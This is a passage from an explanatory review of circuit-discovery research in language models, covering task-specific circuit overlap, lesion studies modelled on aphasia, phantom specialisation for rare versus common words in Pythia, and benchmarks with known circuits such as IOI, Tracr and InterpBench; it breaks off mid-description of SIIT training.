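A gap of 0.7 points does not show that a model has no specialised components. In Gemma 2 2B, each task's EAP-IG circuit includes at least 19 of the 26 MLP blocks. The model probably can't perform any task without that many blocks, and once accuracy is as low as it can go, removing a task's own circuit can't do more damage than removing another task's. The gaps are also near zero in Llama and Qwen, whose circuits contain more heads and overlap less, so the problem is not confined to Gemma's circuits. But the Llama and Qwen circuits also contain many of the same MLP blocks.

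One remedy is to leave the shared components in place and remove only the exclusive ones. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately removed the components common to both circuits and the components found in only one. For this test they used a stricter definition of a circuit, keeping only components that appeared in every example. For every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. But without the components exclusive to addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So at least one of the six tasks has specialised components, which did not show up in the average gap for full circuits. For the other tasks, Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components either are noise from the search or contribute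 to the task but cannot support it alone.

The larger gap for neurons may partly reflect circuit size. A whole-component circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 10% of the model's components, but the average neuron circuit contains only about 1% of its neurons. Removing a smaller share does less damage, which leaves more room for differences between tasks. Consistent with this, the neuron gap under EAP-IG falls from 29.4 to 18.1 points when the search keeps the top 30% for each example instead of the top 10%.

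Neuron circuits also differ greatly in size between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit has about 6,900 neurons and the ARC Challenge circuit about 170. Removing a larger circuit tends to do more damage to all tasks, which could have produced a spurious gap for CopyColors. Circuit size cannot explain the gap for ARC Challenge, which has the smallest circuit of the six and still loses more than half its accuracy when those neurons are removed.

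The figures for Gemma 2 2B also count against the idea that every circuit draws on one shared resource. Addition loses all of its accuracy when its own neuron circuit is removed, and CopyColors and the two ARC tasks lose between 55% and 72% of theirs. When other tasks' circuits are removed, these four tasks lose between 26% and 31% on average. If there were only one resource, one of the four circuits would deplete it least. The task with that circuit would lose at least as much from the removal of each of the other three as from the removal of its own, which is at least 55%. Its average loss from other tasks' circuits would therefore be at least 3/5 of 55%, or 33%, even if the circuits for the remaining two tasks did no harm. The observed averages are all lower. The margin is small for a test of 200 questions, and averages cannot confirm a double dissociation for any particular pair of tasks,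 but the results fit partly separate neurons better than a single resource.

The two remaining tasks show how differences in fragility affect the measure. On logic problems, where guessing gives 50%, the intact Gemma 2 2B scored 51%. Removing a circuit can hardly lower that score, so the missing gap is not evidence of how the model handles logic. On indirect objects, the model scored 100% both with and without the task's circuit. Li and Subramani traced the reason using sparse autoencoder latents, which behaved much like neurons in these tests. Removing the 256 latents that most indirect-object sentences share had no effect on accuracy, but removing each sentence's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, making it more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name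 vary from sentence to sentence. A circuit defined by what most examples share would miss such a mechanism.

### When the method matters more than the task

For the same task and model, the whole-component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP have an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks have an overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG's circuit for addition will therefore usually look more like its circuit for science questions than like RelP's circuit for addition. If circuits mainly reflected how a model does a task, the overlap between methods would be higher than the overlap between tasks. Two studies using different methods could report different circuits for two tasks simply because their methods differ, and a study using one method could find similar circuits for tasks that have little in common.

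Some disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP is to be expected. EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. In Li and Subramani's setup, RelP also estimates the effect of denoising swaps, while EAP-IG estimates the effect of noising swaps, so RelP leans towards components that are sufficient for the task and EAP-IG towards those that are necessary. These differences help explain the disagreement, but they don't make it safe to call either result "the" circuit for addition.

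For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.16 on average, but circuits for different tasks barely overlap. So, as expected, neuron circuits depend more on the task than on the method.

### Grammar and reasoning

Six tasks chosen for variety cannot show whether a model is divided in any particular way. One proposed division comes from neuroscience. Brain imaging suggests that a network of regions responds to language but not to mathematics, music or reasoning about other people's beliefs, although some neuroscientists dispute this. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues proposed that language models might benefit from a similar split between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation).

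Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, who proposed EAP-IG, looked for this split in five existing models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). They used five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects and forming the plurals of invented words, and five functional tasks, such as tracking which object is in which box and naming a country's capital. For each task, they took the smallest EAP-IG circuit of edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

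If formal competence had its own network, circuits for formal tasks should share many edges with one another and few with circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. Each circuit contains about 1% to 3% of a model's edges, so two circuits would overlap by only about 0.01 by chance. The circuits therefore share many more edges than expected by chance, but those for formal tasks overlap only slightly more with one another than with those for functional tasks.

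Hanna and colleagues also found that the circuits share a common core, which they call an MLP backbone. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, and the shared edges mostly connected one MLP block to another. Removing this core from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. So even without the core, these circuits did not divide cleanly by task.

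A second measure, the faithfulness of each circuit when run on the other tasks, gave the proposal more support. The median was 0.11 for formal circuits run on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits run on other functional tasks. When circuits were run on tasks from the other group, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. A clustering algorithm given these scores put all the formal tasks together, and the grouping was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole components or neurons.

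This crossed pattern falls short of a double dissociation because Hanna and colleagues tested what each circuit can do alone, and did not remove it to see on which tasks performance drops. The scores within each group are also very low. A formal circuit that recovers about a tenth of the performance on another formal task is a poor candidate for part of a general grammar network. But low scores don't prove that the mechanisms differ, since a pared-down circuit can fail on a new task if it lacks one necessary edge. Hanna and colleagues say only that shared mechanisms for formal tasks may exist.

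Two earlier studies that removed parts of a model have been criticised for not showing that the damage was specific to language. One identified a "core linguistic region" by finding weights whose removal harmed performance in many languages, but did not check whether other abilities survived. The other selected neurons that responded differently to sentences and to lists of non-words, and showed that setting them to zero damaged the model. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than their neighbours'. This selection method would tend to pick those neurons, and disturbing them ruins performance on any task.

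### Lesions modelled on aphasia

Aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage, provides some of the classic double dissociations. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) reports that, in stroke patients, damage along an upper (dorsal) pathway in the brain was associated with errors in the sounds of words, and damage along a lower (ventral) pathway with errors of meaning. The link between the lower pathway and errors of meaning was nearly identical in two tests.

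Several groups have tried to reproduce such patterns in language models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* that the functions are separable in at least one kind of model. They compared OLMo, an ordinary transformer, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose alternative MLP blocks are called experts. They fine-tuned copies of each model on speech from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which neurons or experts contributed most to the training. Then they damaged up to 2% of these in each original model and gave it a text version of a clinical test scored from 0 to 100.

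Damaging the selected parts lowered the score more than damaging random sets of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm, and the difference was largest at 2% damage. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the view that experts keep language functions more separate.

The evidence for that is weak, because the lesion curves show only a single total score. If one lesion lowers the total faster than another, it may only have hit more important experts. The clinical test has separate parts for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so comparing those parts after each lesion would have been a natural way to look for a double dissociation.

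*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) finds much more entanglement. In the study, 11 models either retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on patients' speech judged whether each answer resembled Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, another type, healthy speech or machine gibberish. The search ranked attention heads by how far removing each one pushed the answer towards the target type. It then removed heads cumulatively until the classifier gave that type a probability above 0.5, and restored any whose removal wasn't needed to stay above that threshold.

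It produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and Wernicke-like answers in 17. But where it found both for the same model and task, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one. Overall, they shared three times as many heads as chance would predict. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between the two effects.

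The lesions also failed on fresh prompts, where only one of 184 answers showed the type of aphasia that the lesion had been chosen to produce. The lesions did still damage performance. The lesioned models got a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact, and they also did worse on general knowledge. The study concludes that it isolated language functions to discrete circuits, which is hard to accept with one success in 184. A search through many combinations of heads for one that makes a single answer look like Broca's aphasia will often succeed by chance, much as repeated damage to a single-mechanism network did for Juola and Plunkett.

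*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* avoids this kind of selection by damaging every layer in turn in five models of about a billion parameters each. Each lesion set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero, and another language model checked the 112,426 resulting outputs for 21 symptoms. Attention lesions produced at least one symptom about as often as MLP lesions did (56.8% of outputs compared with 59.4%). MLP lesions led to more unclear meaning and drifting off topic, while attention lesions led to relatively more trouble with fluency and word forms.

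Of the lesion studies, this one comes closest to a double dissociation. The contrast appeared in all five models and with 18 of 20 prompts, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the total number of symptoms, so the amount of damage does not fully explain it. But the contrast is small. If each mix of symptoms is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per symptom, the distance between the attention and MLP mixes was 3.73 percentage points, or 8.05 when the lesion removed the whole matrix. This suggests that attention and MLP blocks lean towards different jobs, but not that either is dedicated to one. The comparison is also between two broad classes of component that occur in every layer, so it provides little evidence about any particular head or block.

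The separability and entanglement interpretations conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also found that the two types of lesion had similar effects in the ordinary transformer, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* did not test mixture-of-experts models. Whether experts are different is still an open question, and a single total score cannot answer it.

Functions that rely on the same heads can still be separable in another form. The same study tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream and leaves every component intact. The vector for Broca's aphasia was the average activation on Broca patients' speech minus the average on healthy speech, and the Wernicke's vector was built the same way. Two experts labelled the answers to prompts that had not been used to choose where to add the vector or how strongly. The table counts an answer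 under a label if either expert gave it that label.

| Vector added | Answers | Broca-like | Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca | 76 | 44 | 9 |
| Wernicke | 77 | 13 | 44 |

On fresh prompts, each vector mostly produced its own type of aphasic speech, a crossed pattern that the lesions did not produce. But the two vectors point in similar directions, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.79 in every model and task (1 would mean the same direction). Most of each vector is common to aphasic speech in general, and only a small part separates the types. Removing whole heads is probably too coarse to isolate such a small difference.

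## Circuits that differ in structure but not in function

When two tasks have different circuits, the difference could come from the computation, the text of the prompts or chance in the circuit search. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompt were. If the search still returns different circuits for rare and common words, either the model uses separate components for them or the search produces differences that don't affect what the circuits do.

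### The copying task

The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. If the prompt begins "lamp river stone paper cloud garden" and ends "lamp river stone paper cloud", the right prediction is "garden". The words are unrelated, so the model has to find the earlier sequence and copy what came next. Transformers usually do this with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head records, at each position, which word came before. An induction head then attends to a position where the preceding word matches the current one, and copies the word at that position.

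In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band. A typical word occurs about 2.4 times per million tokens of Pythia's training text in the low band, and about 100 times in the very high band. The fifth condition, the control, mixes words from all four bands in proportion to how often they occur. Rare words tend to be longer and more often have a capital letter, so the researchers used only lower-case words that form a single token, and matched the bands for word length.

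The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They ran the search three times for each model in each of five conditions, with a fresh draw of words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits consist of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. They chose each model's pruning threshold using only the control condition and then applied it to every band, so separate tuning cannot explain any differences between bands.

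These circuits are good by the usual standards. Each one outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing it left the model with at most one correct answer out of 225. The four larger models were more than 92% accurate in every band, and each of their circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. The intact Pythia-70M got only 30% to 67% right, so its results are harder to interpret.

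### Apparent specialisation for rare words

The differences between circuits from different frequency bands look systematic. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits from different bands, how much higher the overlap is between repeated searches in the same band, and the average number of edges in the circuits for the least and most common words.

| Model | Overlap between bands | Extra overlap within a band | Edges, low band | Edges, very high band |
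|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.763 | 0.032 | 389 | 419 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.032 | 1,451 | 1,331 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.430 | 0.016 | 3,976 | 3,296 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.465 | 0.013 | 967 | 847 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.366 | 0.019 | 2,567 | 2,024 |

In every model, two circuits from the same band have more in common than two from different bands, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. In the four larger models, the circuits for the rarest words are also bigger than those for the most common words, with 27% more edges in Pythia-1.4B.

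Transfer is also asymmetric. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with low-frequency words reached 92.1% accuracy on high-frequency words, but those found with high-frequency words reached only 71.7% on low-frequency words. A researcher who ran no further tests might well report that the model has extra circuitry for rare words.

Some of this evidence is weak even before further tests. The extra overlap within a band is 8 to 55 edges, in circuits of about 400 to 3,600 edges, which is comparable to the variation between repeated searches. The differences in size are not statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of tests.

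The lopsided transfer is more substantial, but it is not the crossed pattern of a double dissociation. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits from the high and very high bands scored 89.5% and 91.9% on their own words, so the low-frequency circuits did about as well on common words as the circuits found using those words. Doing well on both kinds of word makes a circuit more complete rather than more specialised. The circuits for common words probably lack some edges needed to copy rare words, since the low and medium circuits scored 79.9% and 85.9% on their own words, well above the common-word circuits' 71.7%. But excessive pruning could have removed those edges.

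### Testing the circuits on other bands

If the edges outside the common core serve a particular band, they should help that band much more than the others. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the universal core, meaning the edges that appear in all five conditions. They then added a band's other edges and measured the gain in accuracy, first on that band and then on the other four conditions. Transfer efficiency is the ratio of the two gains:

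transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions / gain on own condition

Transfer efficiency is how much the added edges raise accuracy on other conditions, divided by how much they raise it on their own. A value of 1 means that the edges help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone had an accuracy of 12.4%. The added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The transfer efficiency was 0.81 in Pythia-70M and between 0.93 and 0.96 in the other three models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

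Averaging over all five conditions matters because rare words are harder to copy. In Pythia-1.4B, the low-frequency circuits did 11.4 points worse on their own words than on the others, while the very-high-frequency circuits did 14.4 points better. Each condition counts equally in both the own-words average and the other-words average, so these differences in difficulty cancel out.

The added edges appear to be everything outside the core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them as edges found in only one condition. In every model, the gain on the home condition equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B averaged 87.9% on their own condition and 85.6% on the others, and this 2.3-point difference is exactly the difference between 0.756 and 0.733. The ratio is still a fair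 test of whether whole circuits are interchangeable, but it does not isolate the edges unique to one band.

In models above 70M parameters, edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit, which leaves almost nothing for the unique edges to contribute. Only 1% to 2% of the unique edges turned up in all three searches for the same band, compared with 57% to 82% of the core edges. If the model had dedicated connections for rare words, most of them should reappear when the search runs on a new set of rare words.

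Repeated searches within a band show that circuits can differ in structure without differing much in function. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for the same band. Yet when the researchers tested circuits on a different draw of words from the same band, accuracy was 0.990 to 1.017 times the accuracy on the original draw, averaged over each model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation.

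The result could have been due to ACDC, so the researchers repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, whose circuits overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60. The home advantage did not exceed 4.6 points at any circuit size. However, many of the EAP-IG circuits performed poorly. With as many edges as the ACDC circuits, those in the four larger models recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, which left little room for a home advantage. The comparison is more informative at the larger sizes where the EAP-IG circuits recovered at least half of the model's accuracy. At those sizes, the advantage was 0.8 to 4.6 points.

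### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A transfer test can find a difference between circuits only if it cuts the edges the search left out. Suppose head A sends its output to three later components, B, C and D, and ACDC keeps only the edge from A to B. There are two common ways to run the resulting circuit.

| Edge | ACDC's decision | Value sent in edge-level evaluation | Value sent in source-level evaluation |
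|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Keep | Clean | Clean |
| A → C | Cut | Corrupted | Clean |
| A → D | Cut | Corrupted | Clean |

Edge-level evaluation runs the circuit that ACDC found. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of each component in that circuit, so the result reported for ACDC's circuit comes from a larger one.

The universal core in Pythia-1.4B scored 12.4% at edge level and 97.4% at source level, so source-level evaluation inflated its accuracy by 85 percentage points. The inflation was 22 points in Pythia-70M, and the other models fell in between. A researcher who used source-level evaluation would conclude that the core of Pythia-1.4B can perform the task almost perfectly on its own, although it contains only about a quarter of a circuit's edges and fails on most prompts without the rest.

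Source-level evaluation would also make transfer tests too easy to pass. Two circuits could use the same heads but connect them differently, and both would score near the ceiling on every band. All the main transfer results for the copying task come from edge-level evaluation, so this inflation does not explain them. Inflation is a greater concern for earlier comparisons of circuits across tasks and languages, which Bayat Makou and colleagues say worked at the level of whole components.

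### Swapping internal states between bands

The researchers also tested the intact models. They ran a model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model predicted the second prompt's target. If the model stored its answer in a different form for rare words, the later layers might fail to read it after the swap.

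At the best layer, swaps between bands succeeded at a rate of 0.94 or above in models with at least 160M parameters. Swaps between two prompts from the same band did no better, with a difference of at most 0.004. The success rate for Pythia-70M was only 0.47, but that model often gets the answer wrong without any intervention.

These figures are weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than they look. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the swap worked best at the last layer. After that layer, the model only converts the residual stream into logits, so replacing the stream at the final position replaces the prediction. The swap must therefore succeed whenever the model would have answered the second prompt correctly. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, two more layers follow the swap, so the results do show that those layers treat answers from different bands alike, but not that the earlier layers produce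 the answer in the same way. Two separate mechanisms that wrote their answers in the same form would also pass this test, so most of the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the transfer of circuits.

Word frequency does have one clear effect on the models' internal processing. In all five models, the prediction settled at a later layer for rare words. The researchers measured this by converting the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, as if the model ended there. In Pythia-1.4B the delay was about seven of 24 layers. A more careful conversion, trained separately for each layer, also showed a delay in every model. The cause is unknown. In the four larger models, heads and MLP blocks contributed in nearly the same proportions across frequency bands, so there is no obvious sign that rare words take a different route.

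### The remaining home advantage

The circuits work slightly better on the condition they came from. The advantage is 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points and is statistically significant in all five models. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 2.3 points, or about five of the 225 test prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation. The corrupted prompts replace the second appearance of the five-word sequence with random words from the same band. ACDC therefore chooses edges while the rest of the network carries noise typical of that band, and the resulting circuit may perform slightly better under that kind of noise. This would give the circuit an advantage on its own band even if the model had no mechanism dedicated to that band.

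To check this, they repeated the transfer test with zero and mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the advantage fell to at most 1.2 points. But accuracy in the three largest models also fell below 0.4%, which left almost no room for their circuits to differ in accuracy. Only the two smallest models kept enough accuracy for a comparison, and even Pythia-160M scored no more than 25%.

Under mean ablation, the circuits had 14% to 68% accuracy on their own condition, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant in any model. It may still have persisted, because transfer efficiency ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, compared with 0.81 to 0.97 under resample ablation, so the relative advantage was larger in at least one model. The universal core also scored almost zero in the three largest models, which makes the gains hard to compare with the original ones. With a fifth band of even rarer words,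 which could not be matched for length, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three draws for every model.

The home advantage is therefore probably real under resample ablation, and neither alternative explains where it comes from. It might be a side effect of the noise or a slight specialisation. Either way, it is small compared with the 76 points of accuracy that the edges outside the core add in Pythia-1.4B.

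### Subject–verb agreement

Copying random words is an unusual task, so Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. Each prompt has the form "The curtains near the scaffold", and the model has to prefer "are" to "is" even though the nearer noun is singular. Both nouns come from the same frequency band. The corrupted prompt changes the number of the subject, here from "curtains" to "curtain", which reverses the right answer. The main comparison uses only the three bands that had enough suitable nouns to match for length.

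The edges outside the core again helped all bands about equally, with transfer efficiency between 0.94 and 0.99. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered between 99.6% and 103.8% of the full circuits' accuracy on average. A figure above 100% means the reduced circuit did slightly better than the full one.

The structural signs of specialisation were weaker than in the copying experiment. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches within a band. The circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was lopsided in the opposite direction. This suggests that the size and transfer patterns in the copying experiment are not general effects of word frequency.

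Pythia-410M was the only one of the five models whose circuits showed a functional difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Their home advantage was 1.9 points. The test compares the observed advantage with the advantage under every possible relabelling of the circuits within each draw. Three bands can be labelled in six ways, so three draws give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 relabellings, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/216. Pythia-410M reached that minimum, and correcting for five models gives 5/216, or about 0.023.

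The advantage shrank to 0.2 points under zero ablation and to about zero under mean ablation, but these checks are as weak as they were for copying. Zero ablation reduced the Pythia-410M circuits to 35% accuracy on a choice between two verbs, where guessing would give 50%. Under mean ablation, the added edges had almost no effect. A direct comparison of the ablation methods found no difference that was statistically significant after correction, and the researchers accept that they have not shown the advantage to be an artefact.

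Pythia-410M, the only model with a detectable functional difference, was also the only one in which circuits from different bands overlapped more than circuits from the same band (0.69 compared with 0.63). It therefore had no structural difference to match the functional one, and anyone who used low overlap to decide where to look for specialisation would have skipped it.

### Why equivalent circuits can look different

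ACDC never revisits an edge, so it can return different circuits for the same mechanism. Suppose edges P and Q each carry all the information needed for copying, and the pruning threshold is 0.001. With rare words, cutting P raises the divergence by 0.0009, so ACDC removes P. Cutting Q, the only remaining route, would then raise the divergence by 0.5, so ACDC keeps Q. With common words, cutting P raises the divergence by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps P and can then cut Q with little increase in divergence.

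The two circuits appear to use different routes, although the model can use either route for both kinds of word. This apparent difference comes from a gap of 0.0002 in one measurement. In a large network many edges are this close to the threshold, which may be why Pythia-1.4B had the lowest overlap between circuits but the highest transfer efficiency.

The researchers found some direct evidence for this explanation. They ranked all the edges in each model by EAP-IG score and selected the top edges, matching the number in the ACDC circuit. Between 59% and 84% of the edges unique to one band fell outside that group, compared with 20% to 32% of the core edges. The unique edges therefore tend to be marginal by an independent measure.

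Backup heads make this problem worse because the network can adjust during the search. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023. When ACDC cuts an edge from the main head, a backup may take over, so the cut appears harmless. ACDC may then discard the main head's edge and keep the backup's, which gives a circuit that works but relies on components that do little in normal operation.

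It is still unclear how much true redundancy the Pythia models contain. In the experiments, repeated searches found different circuits that were largely interchangeable, but this doesn't show that the intact model copies words by several independent routes at once. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, which would not happen if a completely separate route remained. The alternative routes probably branch off from a core that all of them need. Previous-token and induction heads, which usually do the copying, are concentrated in that core.

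Shared structure can also be misleading. In 2026, Franco and colleagues found that the same head in the indirect-object circuit can carry different signals when the prompt is worded differently, even though its general role stays the same.

### What the transfer tests could miss

All the models are from the Pythia family, and the largest has 1.4 billion parameters. The words were also not very rare. A typical word in the low band occurs 2.4 times per million, so it would appear about 700,000 times in the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. A model has many chances to learn to copy such a word with its ordinary mechanisms. The separate test of even rarer words gave similar results under resample ablation, with transfer efficiency between 0.92 and 0.96 in the four larger models, but those words still occur about 0.7 times per million.

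Another limit is that ACDC makes a single decision about each edge across all token positions in the prompt. If rare words used an edge at one position and common words used it at another, both circuits would contain the edge and transfer would look perfect. To check for this, the researchers calculated EAP-IG scores separately for each position. The edges that two circuits shared had very similar profiles across positions, with an average similarity of 0.978 to 0.990 between bands and 0.981 to 0.995 within a band (1 means identical). The gap between the two comparisons is tiny but statistically reliable. The researchers did not run the stronger test of searching for circuits position by position.

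Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that a home advantage must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the transfer test to detect it 80% of the time. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because their calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent even though they come from only three draws of words. The procedure can detect large differences, since it found separate mechanisms in small models that the researchers had deliberately trained to have two, but it would usually miss a specialised mechanism that adds only one percentage point of accuracy.

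Finally, edges between heads and whole MLP blocks cannot reveal specialisation among the neurons inside a block. There is some evidence of such specialisation. *Distributed Specialization* describes functional specialisation for rare tokens among neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) examines the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models and finds that the neurons providing extra capacity for rare tokens are scattered through the layer. It also finds that the model reaches these neurons through the same attention patterns it uses for other tokens. An edge-level circuit would look the same whether or not such neurons were active. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether circuits made of single neurons are as interchangeable as these edge circuits.

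## Models whose circuits are known in advance

The experiments on rare and common words compared circuits with one another, but they could not show that any of the circuits was correct, because nobody knows which edges Pythia uses to copy a word. To test whether a search picks the right components, researchers need a model in which they know what each component does without relying on the method under test. Some have used circuits that other people worked out by hand. Others have compiled circuits from programs, trained networks to follow a given circuit, or planted new behaviour in chosen components. These constructed circuits are more trustworthy than the ones worked out by hand, but most of them are in models far simpler than a real language model.

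### Published circuits as answer keys

The known circuit most often used to test interpretability methods is for indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. In simplified form, it has three stages. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on to name-mover heads, which raise the logit of "Mary", the name that isn't repeated.

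Conmy and colleagues used published circuits like this one to test ACDC. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random edge in the true circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.5. For example, if a model has five edges and a method ranks the two circuit edges first and third, it correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of a circuit edge and an outside edge, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. On the published circuits, ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing, an older method that learns by gradient descent which components it can switch off.

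The IOI circuit used as the answer key came from patching experiments, so a method that disagrees with it may be right. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, tested the circuit on 10,000 prompts. They replaced one component's activation at a time with its value from another prompt and counted how often GPT-2 small then gave the wrong answer. Replacing the activation of the first layer's MLP block made the answer wrong 99.9% of the time. Wang's team had not studied that block, so the answer key omits it, and a search method that finds it gets a lower score.

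Components in the published circuit had an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for those outside it, but some outside components had larger effects than some inside. The small effects inside the circuit may reflect redundancy. The effects outside it may be overstated, because the count includes prompts that the intact model would also have got wrong. Most outside components score between 0.7% and 0.8%, as they would if that were the model's ordinary error rate.

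Bayat Makou and colleagues note that different combinations of search method and metric find different parts of the IOI circuit, and that no combination finds all its heads. Because the accepted description of the circuit is itself uncertain, it is hard to tell whether the methods or the description is wrong.

In 2024, Miller and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the best circuit depends on the kind of ablation used to test it. Zero ablation removes a signal that is constant across prompts, while resample ablation leaves it in place. So if a head's output signals on every IOI prompt that a person's name should come next, the circuit needs that head under zero ablation but can leave it out under resample ablation.

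The choice of corrupted prompt matters in the same way. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to choosing between the right name and a random name. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The toolkit therefore reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score.

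Even a complete IOI circuit would be a poor test of specialisation, because it would list the heads GPT-2 small needs for this task but not what else those heads do.

### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, produces transformers whose circuits are known in advance. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to computations that attention heads and MLP blocks can perform. Tracr then works out weights that make a transformer carry out the program, without training.

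One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. An MLP block can do this because each mark depends only on the token itself. The program then averages the marks so far, which an attention head can do by attending equally to the current position and all earlier ones.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
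| Token | x | a | x | b |
| Mark written by the MLP block | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average computed by the head | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The circuit runs from the MLP block to the head and on to the output. The model has no unplanned routes, because the compiler put nothing else in it.

Tracr models, whose circuits are known with certainty, make the test too easy. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and the program uses only a small part of the activations. They also lack superposition, the tendency of trained networks to represent many features in the same set of neurons. Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix of the "x" model with that of an ordinary network trained on the same task. The KL divergence was 6.87, compared with 0.16 for a network trained by their own method. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream to make Tracr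 models more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues reported that edge pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly. Failing this test would be strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method works on trained models. In a Tracr model, the edges outside the circuit have no effect, whereas in Pythia many edges have small effects close to the pruning threshold.

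### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues built the InterpBench benchmark to provide models with realistic weights and known circuits. It contains 86 small transformers. They trained 85 to follow Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified IOI circuit.

The training builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. IIT trains the network on the swaps that researchers use to test causal abstraction, penalising it whenever its output differs from the algorithm's.

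IIT can leave unplanned routes to the output because it only swaps the values of components in the circuit. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and component A is meant to do the whole calculation. After training, A outputs 3x + 2, but two other components output 5x and −5x. These cancel, so the network's answer is always correct, and swapping A's value has exactly the planned effect. But swapping the value of either of the other two would change the answer, even though neither is in the circuit.

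Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. Before training, the researchers assign each head and MLP block in the Tracr model to one in the same layer of a larger network, with up to four heads per layer so that some are left over. Training then repeats three steps:

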